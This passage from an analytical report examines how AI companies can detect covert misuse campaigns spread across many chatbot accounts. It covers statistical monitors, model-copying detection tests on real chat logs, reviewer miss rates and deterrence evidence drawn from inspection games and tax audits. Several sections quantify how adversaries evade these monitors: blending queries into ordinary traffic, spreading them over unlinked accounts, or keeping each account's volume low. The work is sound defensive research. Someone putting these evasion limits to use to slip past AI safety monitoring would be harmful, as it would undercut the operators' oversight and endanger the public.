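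A good appeals process would weaken the objection, because an innocent user could recover an account more easily than an adversary could. Anthropic presents its own checks partly as a chance to appeal. A spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) said the checks apply to a small group of flagged users, who can appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. Appeals do not stop adversaries from moving to a rival provider, and Greenblatt says the whole proposal does not help against models that people can download and run themselves.

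## Tests of monitors that combine evidence across accounts and weeks

Where identity checks are weak, a company can still look for accounts that work together. Software can compare queries from thousands of accounts over many weeks and add up signs too faint to justify action on any one query. A sampled query exposes a campaign only if a reviewer recognises it, so when the recognition probability s is close to zero, even reading every query achieves little. A monitor that adds up evidence needs only a small, steady difference between the campaign's traffic and everyone else's.

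Suppose 1.5% of ordinary queries concern some specialised subject, against 3% of queries from a particular group of accounts. A reviewer can infer almost nothing about the sender from one query on the subject. But 1,000 ordinary queries would include about 15 on the subject, and 1,000 from the group would include about 30. The ordinary count typically varies by about four by chance, so 30 would be very unusual for ordinary users. The gap grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

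### How long the evidence takes to add up

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how long a test of this kind takes, and Khilar applies the result to AI monitoring. Each week the monitor calculates how many times more likely the week's traffic would be with a campaign than without one. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. During a campaign the total rises by an average of D a week, so detection takes about

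ln(1/α) / D weeks.

D (relative entropy) measures how much campaign traffic differs from ordinary traffic, and is zero if the two are identical. If α is 1% and D is 0.1 a week, detection takes 46 weeks on average.

A D of 0.1 is a weak signal. If the monitor gives each week a score with a standard deviation of 1, a campaign with this D raises the average score by 0.45. A monitor that tested each week separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would flag this campaign in only 3% of weeks. Over 46 weeks, it would have a 75% chance of catching the campaign, but also a 37% chance of raising a false alarm on innocent traffic. The running total takes about as long to catch the campaign, but keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% however long it runs.

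Halving D doubles the wait, whereas making α much stricter lengthens it comparatively little. A company that watches a million groups might want α at one in a million, which only triples the wait, to 138 weeks. An adversary who comes to resemble ordinary users more closely therefore delays detection, but becomes undetectable only if D falls to zero. The delay may be enough, however, because the base-case campaign of 200 queries lasts less than ten weeks at three answers a day. D would have to be about 0.5 for the average detection to come before the campaign ends.

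Wald's test also requires knowing what both kinds of traffic look like. Khilar uses a substitute that needs only a record of past weeks and still keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α. However, the substitute takes three weeks to detect even a blatant campaign. Its running total must reach 4.6 to raise an alarm, and with 320 past samples of traffic, a week that looks stranger than every week on record adds at most 2.24.

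### How much can hide in ordinary traffic

The same arithmetic limits how much unusual activity can escape notice. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful for the adversary's project, and suppose the monitor knows which accounts to compare with ordinary users. Out of n queries, pn would be useful anyway. Khilar shows that the adversary can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

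more before the evidence reaches the alarm level. This is a square-root law: the hidden excess can grow only with the square root of total traffic.

In Khilar's example, the project is to collect answers to mathematics questions, which make up 1.48% of ordinary queries, and the accounts send 1,640 queries a week in total. Over twelve weeks, about 291 useful queries would be unremarkable, and the law allows 51 more. Over 48 weeks, the allowed excess only doubles, to 103, so it falls from about four queries a week to two.

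The law allows far fewer queries on rare subjects. If only one query in a million is useful, the approximation breaks down, but the exact version allows fewer than two such queries in twelve weeks. This limit assumes the monitor can recognize the dangerous questions. If it can only recognize a broader category that makes up 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the law allows about 15 queries on top of the 20 expected from ordinary traffic. Better recognition therefore helps this kind of monitor as much as it helps a human reviewer.

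The larger assumption is that the monitor knows which accounts to compare. Khilar derives a similar limit on the number of accounts for a monitor that can see what each account is interested in but not which accounts belong together. If 0.25% of ordinary accounts share the adversary's interest, about 14 campaign accounts could go undetected for twelve weeks in a population of 100,000. This limit grows with the square root of the population, so it would be about 1,400 among a billion accounts. An adversary with 20 accounts would be far below that, so the company would have to narrow the search before the statistics could help.

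### Small losses from a nuclear plant

Nuclear inspectors worked on the same problem decades earlier. To check that nobody has removed material from a plant, they take the amount present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Because of measurement errors, it is rarely zero even when nothing has been stolen, so a thief who takes a little at a time can go undetected. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, by Avenhaus and Jaech, is about dividing such a balance into shorter periods or smaller areas.

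Suppose inspectors draw up twelve monthly balances, each with an independent error of about 1 kg, and a thief takes half a kilogram a month. If the inspectors test each month separately and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, they have an 18% chance of catching the thief. If they add up the twelve balances and test the total once, with the same chance of a false alarm, they have a 53% chance. If the thief instead takes all 6 kg in one month, the monthly tests would almost certainly detect the theft, while testing the yearly total would still have a 53% chance of detecting it.

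But the thief chooses the pattern and will avoid the one that monthly tests catch. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) treats this as a game in which the thief needs to take a fixed total and the inspector has a fixed false-alarm rate. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the inspector's best test uses only the sum of the balances. In the example, the thief does best by taking the same amount every month.

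Pooling has a further advantage in a real plant, because one month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory. Overestimating that inventory makes the first month's balance too low and the second month's too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel when the balances are added. The inspector can therefore ignore every inventory between the first and the last.

The proof assumes that the timing of detection does not matter. Avenhaus and Zamir find that if early detection has value, the inspector should be ready to raise an alarm before the end, and a high first balance should lower the threshold for the second. The thief can respond by abandoning the plan when the first balance looks suspicious. Even with two periods, the equations were too complex to solve except numerically. Avenhaus (1984) likewise reports that for monitoring with no end date, theory offered only a general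 framework, and inspectors had to choose among plausible procedures.

An AI company has no end date either, and it does not know when a campaign might begin. The usual tool for this case is a running total that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's score − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The allowance k makes the total drift downwards in ordinary weeks, and the floor at zero stops a quiet year from offsetting a later campaign. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, later work proved that this method gives the shortest expected delay in the worst case. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test*, which documents nuclear accounting software, recommends setting k at half the size of the loss that inspectors want to detect. It adds that inspectors might run two totals on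 the same data, one tuned to abrupt losses and one to slow ones. An AI company could do the same for hurried and patient adversaries.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because there is no fixed baseline for what a billion people will ask a chatbot next month. If no one has diverted material from a plant, the laws of physics make its expected material balance zero.

### A test on real chat logs

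Khilar's October 2026 study of model copying is the closest test of these ideas on AI traffic. It uses data from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treats each internet address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. Khilar added 50 coordinated accounts to each week's traffic, which together sent about 1,640 queries. Each account sent about as many queries as a typical user, so volume alone would not reveal it.

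The monitor turns each account's queries into a numerical summary of their topics and compares it with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts whose topics depart from the norm together, and compares that group's score with the scores from past weeks.

The last comparison is necessary because ordinary users can look coordinated too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the week's most coordinated innocent group usually does. If innocent groups exactly like the campaign appear in one week in ten, a monitor that raises false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch at most 10% of such campaigns.

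The table gives the share of weeks in which each detector raised an alarm, in samples of 64 to 252 accounts from the 17 later weeks.

| Traffic | Best detector | Other two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.9% | 1.8% and 1.9% |
| Plain copying campaign | 100% | 86% and 97% |
| Campaign mixed with ordinary prompts | 57% | 0% and 0% |
| Campaign closely matched to ordinary users | 4% | 0% and 0% |
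| Innocent customer testing a model from ten accounts | 100% | 87% and 97% |

In other versions of the test, the best detector caught between 50% and 96% of the mixed campaigns. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks, even when the campaign was plain.

The detectors respond to any group with an unusual shared topic, whatever its purpose, as the innocent customer in the last row shows. An alarm should therefore lead to human review, not automatic bans. The detectors still give reviewers a good place to start. When one fired in the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, though it flagged less than a third of the campaign's accounts.

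The two weaker detectors caught roughly 20% and 40% of mixed campaigns in the weeks Khilar used to develop them, but none after Khilar froze the design. By Khilar's measure, ordinary users were about twice as coordinated in the later period, so a company would have to keep measuring its own traffic. Seventeen weeks are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 2%. Khilar calculates that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

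There is the least evidence on adding up results over many weeks, which matters most for a patient adversary. Repeating the weekly test works poorly because it raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign. With the stricter running total, the two weaker detectors caught plain campaigns in the third week, after the adversary had sent about 4,900 queries. Khilar did not try the running total with the best detector.

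That would be a valuable experiment, because Wald's method exploits small but consistent differences. The best detector scored closely matched campaigns above ordinary traffic in 97% of comparisons, though hardly ever by enough to raise an alarm. However, some of the difference may be an artefact of how Khilar built the campaign accounts, which was by drawing prompts from a pool. Accounts filled with random real prompts also scored above ordinary traffic in 88% of comparisons.

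### When the campaign is a tiny part of the traffic

The 50 coordinated accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. In larger populations, where they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%. On a service with 100,000 accounts, the same 50 would make up 0.05%.

The difficulty was finding the campaign accounts. When Khilar gave the scoring method the true list, those accounts stood out clearly in populations of up to 10,000, but the detector's own search selected other groups. Payment or device records would help most in this search, by supplying the first few accounts.

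False alarms also become unmanageable at scale. Khilar estimates that one of the detectors would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. At the same rate, a service with a billion accounts would flag 1.6 million innocent accounts a week. A company might do better by first narrowing the population to people who ask about a topic such as virology, so that a campaign's accounts would make up a larger share of those monitored. But the innocent users in that group would also resemble the adversary more closely, and nobody has published a test of this approach on real traffic.

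The study also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, or fewer than five in its largest samples. If an adversary spread the base-case campaign over 20 accounts and ten weeks, each account would send one query a week, too few for Khilar's detection rates to apply.

### Why copying a model takes more queries

Copying a model takes a large number of answers because each one improves the copy only slightly. The small model in Khilar's tests initially solved 3.5% of the mathematics problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 answers, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. Real copying campaigns have run to millions of queries. A person with a dangerous project can understand an answer on first reading and apply it the same day, and needs to ask only about what they do not already know.

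The base-case adversary sends only 200 queries in total, which makes the person harder to detect by adding up evidence. Khilar's simulated copying campaigns sent eight times as many every week. If one week of such a campaign produced just enough evidence for an alarm, 200 equally distinctive queries would produce about an eighth of the evidence needed. Questions about weapons are rarer than questions about mathematics, so each could provide more evidence, but only if the monitor can distinguish them from coursework.

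It also makes the study's most encouraging result, that hidden campaigns kept at most 42% of the benefit of a plain one, less relevant to weapons. With a different model that already had most of the skill, 100 queries delivered the whole benefit, and Khilar measured no loss from hiding the campaign. A trained scientist with a few gaps to fill may be closer to that second case. The 42% figure is also rough, because it comes from one small model and 400 test problems. The best hidden campaign's gain of 4.4 points amounts to about 18 of those problems.

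### Monitors tested on shorter campaigns

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a defence on accounts with 10 to 400 queries, a range that includes the base case. The paper is an updated version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. Software scores every prompt for suspicion and keeps the 30 most suspicious from each account, however old they are. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. Monitors that look only at recent queries lose early evidence as an account grows, and this defence avoids that weakness.

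The study measured how often a monitor ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Reading an account's most suspicious prompts together raised this figure from 71% to 86% for a large general-purpose model, but only from 76% to 79% for a smaller model trained on similar examples. The larger model was apparently better at connecting separate questions.

The improvement from 71% to 86% would raise the share of harmful accounts a company catches from about 6% to 21%, if it is willing to flag 1% of innocent accounts and the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width. False alarms rose when harmful queries were a small part of an account's traffic, but the test was demanding. Its harmless prompts also came from questions about hazardous subjects, so the monitor had to distinguish adversaries from something like specialists. Most chatbot users would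 be easier to clear.

The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues groups similar transcripts from different accounts and sums the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the total is large enough, a language model reads the transcripts together. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of divided attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87%, compared with 75% for the standard monitor at a similar false-alarm rate.

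Even in the harder of these tests, harmful conversations were far more common than on a public service. The monitor still refused more innocent conversations than harmful ones, because it refused 1.47% of innocent conversations and only about one conversation in 100 was harmful.

A two-month trial with six human testers gave more direct evidence that information from other accounts helps a monitor. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra material within the same conversation helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. A human reviewer might likewise learn more from a few similar sessions than from the rest of a long one.

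All of these methods work better when an adversary keeps using the same accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured this by simulating manipulation of Amazon product reviews. They kept the false reviews the same and varied only how often the same accounts posted them. As reuse increased, the chance that their method ranked a participating account above an ordinary one rose from 50% to 80%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that when a company cannot link an adversary's accounts at all, an effective defence needs something beyond the queries, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for each new account.

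## Laboratory experiments on inspectors and the people they inspect

Software can pick out suspicious accounts, but a person usually decides what to do about them. The base case assumes that reviewers recognise half of the campaign queries they read, and the deterrence thresholds assume that adversaries weigh their gains against their losses. Little direct evidence from AI misuse bears on either assumption, but psychologists have long studied how people search for rare things, and economists have had volunteers play inspection games for money.

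### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a similar experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% when one bag in 50 did.

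Even after training, airport screeners find weapons more reliably when weapons are common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. They did best on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

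The best evidence from experienced professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Fifty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 of these (30%). When six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, they missed 12% of the cancers. Every cancer missed in the clinic was visible, since at least one of the six found it in the later session, and all six found seven of the 15. The later session was also obviously an experiment, but one would expect radiologists to try harder with what they believe are real patients.

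Very rare targets may be much harder to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items may also have been harder to see, but players seemed to respond to the frequency of each kind of item separately. A reviewer who sees fraud every day could therefore still overlook a biological campaign.

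### From X-rays to chat logs

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers examine fewer objects before giving up and want more evidence before they report one. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found that inattention also causes misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Somebody reading chat logs could make all of these mistakes. Other laboratory errors probably matter less for text. For example, some searchers get so used to pressing "no" that they press it before they have finished looking, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on an account is unlikely to do that.

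A baggage screener only has to determine whether a bag contains a gun, but a reviewer of text has to infer what somebody wants an answer for. When material is ambiguous, the rarity of real targets can lead people to flag too much rather than too little. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with a tendency to stretch a category as clear examples of it become rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a real campaign might start to mistake a virology student's homework for one, which would raise false alarms without helping to catch anyone.

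People who judge the same text often disagree about intent. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators rated AI systems' answers to risky requests. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.82 for a clear yes-or-no label, between 0.49 and 0.61 for whether the answer gave substantial help, and between 0.08 and 0.25 for a score of intent. If two reviewers each call half of all cases harmful, a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of cases and a kappa of 0.2 means they agree on 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The intent score had five parts, which may explain some of the disagreement, and the annotators had no account history to read.

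Expertise should help reviewers, but studies differ widely in how much they use. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) recruited four computer science undergraduates to judge requests that could serve good or bad ends, while *SciHazard* (2026) had three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rate each sample of hazardous science. Test sets like these tend to contain a far higher proportion of harmful material than a real queue does. *OpenSafeIntent*, for example, groups its prompts in threes, with one benign, one malicious and one that could be either. No published experiment seems to vary how rare harmful requests are in a review queue and count how many of them reviewers miss.

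Until somebody runs that experiment, the visual studies give a rough idea of how far s might fall. The table assumes that reviewers recognise 50% of campaign queries when such queries are common, and reduces that rate by the same proportion as in each study.

| Source of the reduction | Targets found when common | Targets found when rare | Recognition probability (s) | Detection probability (P) |
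|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | – | – | 50% | 63% |
| Radiologists | 88% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Volunteers searching luggage | 80% | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| Players of the baggage game | 92% | 27% | 15% | 25% |

A cautious company might plan for an s of 20%, which gives a P of 33%. Review would then deter only adversaries who would lose at least twice what they hope to gain, whereas at a P of 63% a loss of 58% of the hoped-for gain is enough. The highest harm score at which the company could rely on sampling under the splitting-proof rule would also fall, from 23 to about 7. The company would have to raise its review rate from 1% to 2.5% to get P back to 63%.

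How well software filters the queue determines which row of the table applies. With the error rates assumed earlier, a first classifier leaves reviewers with one real case in about 1,100 flags, in the range where the game's players did worst. A second monitor raises this to one in 13, close to the 10% that many laboratory studies use as their low frequency, so it may improve s as well as save time. But the gain could disappear for rare kinds of misuse. If only one real case in 100 concerns biology, a general reviewer sees a real biology case once in every 1,300 flags. Sending all the biology flags to a few specialists would raise the frequency they see to about one in 13, if the software is as accurate in biology as elsewhere.

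### Test cases and other remedies

Wolfe says that telling people to concentrate does not work because they have little voluntary control over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including a second searcher and a forced delay before answering. Only short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, but they also raised false alarms.

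Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread test cases with known targets through the task instead. Students searched for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters. After each test case, the screen showed where the target was. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at letters resembling the targets in the test cases, but did not examine more letters. A further experiment suggested that the test cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

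Test cases improved detection only for the kinds of target they contained. When every test case showed one letter, detection of the other did not improve. An AI company that tests its reviewers only on past campaigns might therefore not help them recognise new kinds of campaign.

Test cases are also an inefficient way to raise P. The students in the eye-tracking experiment did 50 test searches for every 150 real ones, so they did a third more work for an 11% rise in detection. Because P depends on r times s, reviewers who spent that time reading a third more real queries would gain about three times as much. Fewer test cases might work nearly as well, but the experiment did not include a condition with fewer.

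A better reason to insert test cases is to measure s, the rate at which reviewers recognise dangerous queries. If they recognise 50 out of 100 realistic test queries, s is probably between 40% and 60%, which puts P in the base case between 55% and 70%. Reviewers can't measure s by reading more real queries, because nobody finds out about most of the campaigns they miss.

Measured detection rates are only reliable if the test cases are realistic. Airports in many countries project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the system at one European airport. Screeners there detected 88% of the projected weapons. But 51 of the screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving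 a gun on top of a small purse, so high scores may partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

Evans and colleagues disguised their test cases more carefully. They gave each test patient a fictitious name, number and medical record, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. A test account would need similar care, since reviewers could recognize one that had no history before its first suspicious question.

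Another remedy is to change the task. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most like a target in every display, even when no target was there, and this greatly reduced the effect of rarity. For AI review, this would mean asking which of 20 accounts looks most like a campaign. But someone must still decide whether that account really is one, and Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned at this second step. Rewards help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but frequency still had the stronger influence.

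Results on second readers are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* showed people the same displays twice and found that, in one set, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. Even if the two readers' misses are independent, a second reader is usually a poor use of time when s is low. At an s of 20%, reading 1% of queries twice gives a P of 51%, while reading 2% of them once gives 55%. Second readers make more sense for the most harmful classes, where reviewers already read every query.

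### Inspection games played for money

The other assumption concerns the adversary. In the game between inspector and violator, theory predicts that heavier penalties reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Rauhut tested this prediction on 196 students in Leipzig in *Crime and Punishment* (2006), and later published the experiment as *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009).

The students first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and sorted everyone into new groups of four for each of 30 rounds. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and the other two each inspected one of them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to see what their player had done, and received 10 for catching a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

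The table compares the predictions with estimates from Rauhut's regression for the sessions that began with the heavy fine.

| | Light fine, predicted | Light fine, observed | Heavy fine, predicted | Heavy fine, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who steal | 50% | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Inspectors who inspect | 83% | 58% | 20% | 43% |

The heavier fine did reduce theft, largely because inspectors cut inspections by only 15 percentage points, where the theory predicted 63. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compared the results with simulated players who misjudged one another or chose partly at random, and concluded that people do both. A company that sets its review budget once a year would adjust even more slowly than these inspectors, so Tsebelis's paradox gives it little reason to avoid heavier penalties.

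The thieves did not follow the threshold rule closely either. Under the light fine, theft earned about 1.5 points on average at the observed inspection rate, yet 31% of players did not steal. Under the heavy fine, theft lost almost 6 points on average, yet 48% still stole. If adversaries behave the same way, attempts will fall gradually as P rises, with no sharp drop at the threshold. Some people will try even when they should clearly expect to lose, and a company needs to stop them by denial.

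Theft also changed with experience. In the sessions that began with the light fine, it started about 16 percentage points lower and then rose as the rounds went on, and a patient adversary has much longer than 30 rounds to learn.

Rauhut suggests rewarding inspectors well, because the predicted theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. Doubling the reward from 10 to 20 points should halve theft to 25%. Inspections in this game were never wrong, but a reviewer paid a bonus for each campaign found would have a reason to see campaigns in innocent accounts.

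*Encouraging compliance* (2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for obeying it. In theory, fines reduce violations but bonuses increase them, because an inspector who must pay a bonus to every honest person has less reason to inspect. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

The stakes in these games are tiny compared with those in a dangerous project. Rauhut's players had about 5 euros at risk on average, and an inspector paid 10 cents to inspect. Using students as subjects may be a smaller problem, because Khadjavi, in *Deterrence works for criminals*, found that the threat of punishment reduced theft among prisoners in a stealing game, as it did among students. But prisoners playing for small sums are not ideologues, and nobody in these games was working towards a goal that made each further theft more valuable.

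People in laboratory tax experiments often cheat more just after an audit, which is another departure from the theory. The economist Luigi Mittone called this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers' belief that a second shell will not land where the first one did. One explanation is that people think another audit so soon is unlikely. With random sampling this is a mistake, because the next query is as likely to be read as the last. An adversary who hurried to finish after a warning would gain nothing by it, and would do worse if the company reviewed recently warned accounts more often.

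## Field evidence from tax audits, cargo inspection and cash reporting

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed people whom the British tax authority had picked at random for an audit. These people reported more tax than comparable taxpayers for at least five years afterwards. They showed no bomb-crater effect, the rise in cheating after an audit seen among the volunteers.

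Tax offices, like AI companies, can examine only a small share of what people send them. They choose some audits at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of an audit from the effect of whatever made a taxpayer look suspicious.

### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran a field experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

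Past audits and threatening letters both raised the income that people reported themselves, and letters that said an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters that stated a lower chance. Neither audits nor letters changed the income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority. This is good evidence that people respond to a stated chance of detection. The base-case P of 63% falls between the chances stated in the two kinds of letter, so an adversary who believed that figure might respond too. But the Danish letters came from an authority that knew each person's name and could clearly carry out the threat.

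Audits in three countries show how much third-party reporting matters. For each kind of income, the table gives the share of recipients who auditors found had under-reported it. The American figures come from *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015), which studied about 60,000 random audits of tax returns for 2006 to 2009.

| | Denmark | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
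| Self-employment income | 44.9% | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| Wages | 2.6% | 28.5% | 5.1% |

The British figure for wages is high partly because only a third of British taxpayers file a return, mostly those whose tax is hard to collect automatically. Even these filers under-reported only 3.5% of wages, compared with 26.1% of self-employment income.

An employer's wage report makes detection of underreported income almost certain, because software can compare the report with the tax return. AI companies rarely have anything similar, since nobody else reports what a user intends to do with an answer. The closest equivalent is probably a university or employer confirming why a researcher needs access to restricted material.

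The British figures also show that many people are more honest than the deterrence threshold predicts. The yearly chance of an audit was about 2.8%, and the largest possible penalty equalled the unpaid tax. With that penalty, a taxpayer who cared only about money would cheat whenever the chance of detection was below 50%, yet about 41% of people with self-employment income complied. Suspicious returns face a higher risk of audit, but probably not high enough to explain this. Many people presumably pay because they think they should, and a company can't count on that motive in somebody planning mass harm.

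### What an audit changes

Advani and colleagues studied more than 53,000 returns that the tax authority selected for random audit. The authority completed about two-thirds of these audits. On average, an audit found £826 in unpaid tax, and the audited person reported £1,230 more tax over the next five years than they otherwise would have. In the published version of the study, Advani and colleagues (2023) conclude that 60% to 65% of the revenue from an audit comes from this later change in behaviour.

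The study compares three explanations for the effect of an audit. If the audit taught people that penalties were worse than they had thought, the effect should be permanent. If it made another audit seem more likely, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. If it mainly gave the authority information, the effect should last longest for steady income such as pensions, because last year's amount is a better guide to this year's than it is for business profit. In that case, only people whose returns contained errors should respond, since auditing a correct return gives the authority no new information.

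The evidence fits the third explanation best. Six years after its peak, the effect on pension income was still at 80% of that level, while the effect on self-employment income was close to zero after three years. Among people with more than one kind of income, the effect faded faster for the less steady kind in eight comparisons out of ten, which would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time. Only people with errors on their returns changed their behaviour, whether or not they had paid a penalty.

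An AI company would therefore gain most from review if it could remember what it learned about a person. Unlike a taxpayer, an adversary with unlinked accounts can start again under a new name.

American taxpayers responded similarly. An audit raised their reported taxable income by about $1,110 a year, or 2.7%. Reported wages rose by 0.4%, while reported self-employment income rose by 7.5%. The effect on self-employment income disappeared after about four years, and in the fifth and sixth years audited people reported less than they would have without an audit. In the published version, DeBacker and colleagues (2018) also find that the effect is short-lived where no third party reports the income.

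The Americans had less reason to respond, because the letter announcing the audit told them that the selection was random, so a second audit was no more likely than before. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that many people misunderstood this, and find weaker or shorter effects among those likely to understand the system better. People who paid somebody to prepare their return drifted back towards their old behaviour after three years, while the effect persisted for those who did not. An earlier study by the same researchers found that companies became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for several years after an audit. A well-funded group with technical advisers is probably more like those companies than like an individual taxpayer.

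Passing an audit may encourage cheating. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, found that British taxpayers whom auditors cleared were less compliant afterwards. Advani and colleagues question the comparison behind that result and find no change among cleared taxpayers. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, which studies ordinary rather than random audits, also finds no improvement when auditors assess no extra income. An audit that misses the problem therefore seems, at best, to have no deterrent effect. An AI user usually doesn't know that a reviewer has read and dismissed a query, so a mistaken clearance is less likely to embolden them.

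The form of contact may matter too. In the American data, audits by letter had the largest effect on later reporting and face-to-face audits had the smallest. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite average costs of $564 for an audit by letter and $6,418 for one face to face, so a tax office could conduct about 11 audits by letter for the price of one face to face. However, the tax office did not choose the type of audit at random, and the people it interviewed may have differed from the rest. An AI company could send warnings even more cheaply, but a patient adversary would learn from a warning which account had attracted attention.

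Most tax evaders have little in common with a patient adversary. Of the British taxpayers who underpaid, 60% owed £1,000 or less, while the 4% who owed more than £10,000 accounted for over 42% of the missing money. *Who does and doesn't pay taxes?* (Advani, 2020) attributes half of all under-reporting to 2% of taxpayers. An average effect mostly describes the many small evaders. To prevent mass harm, an AI company needs to know how the most determined few respond, and none of these studies measures that.

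### Nuclear weapons in shipping containers

*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) models the attacker whose motives come closest to those of an adversary seeking dangerous help from AI. It uses public data to estimate when a terrorist group would try to ship a nuclear bomb into the United States. The model describes a real port system, but the terrorists' decisions are calculated rather than observed.

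The group gains v if the bomb gets through, equal to the damage it does, and pays a to acquire and ship it. The United States may retaliate, which costs the group R₁ after a successful attempt and R₀ after a failed one. Let P be the share of containers that inspectors check, multiplied by the chance that a check finds a bomb that is there. The attempt is then worth

(1 − P)(v − R₁) − P·R₀ − a

and the group stays away when P is above

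(v − R₁ − a)/(v − R₁ + R₀)

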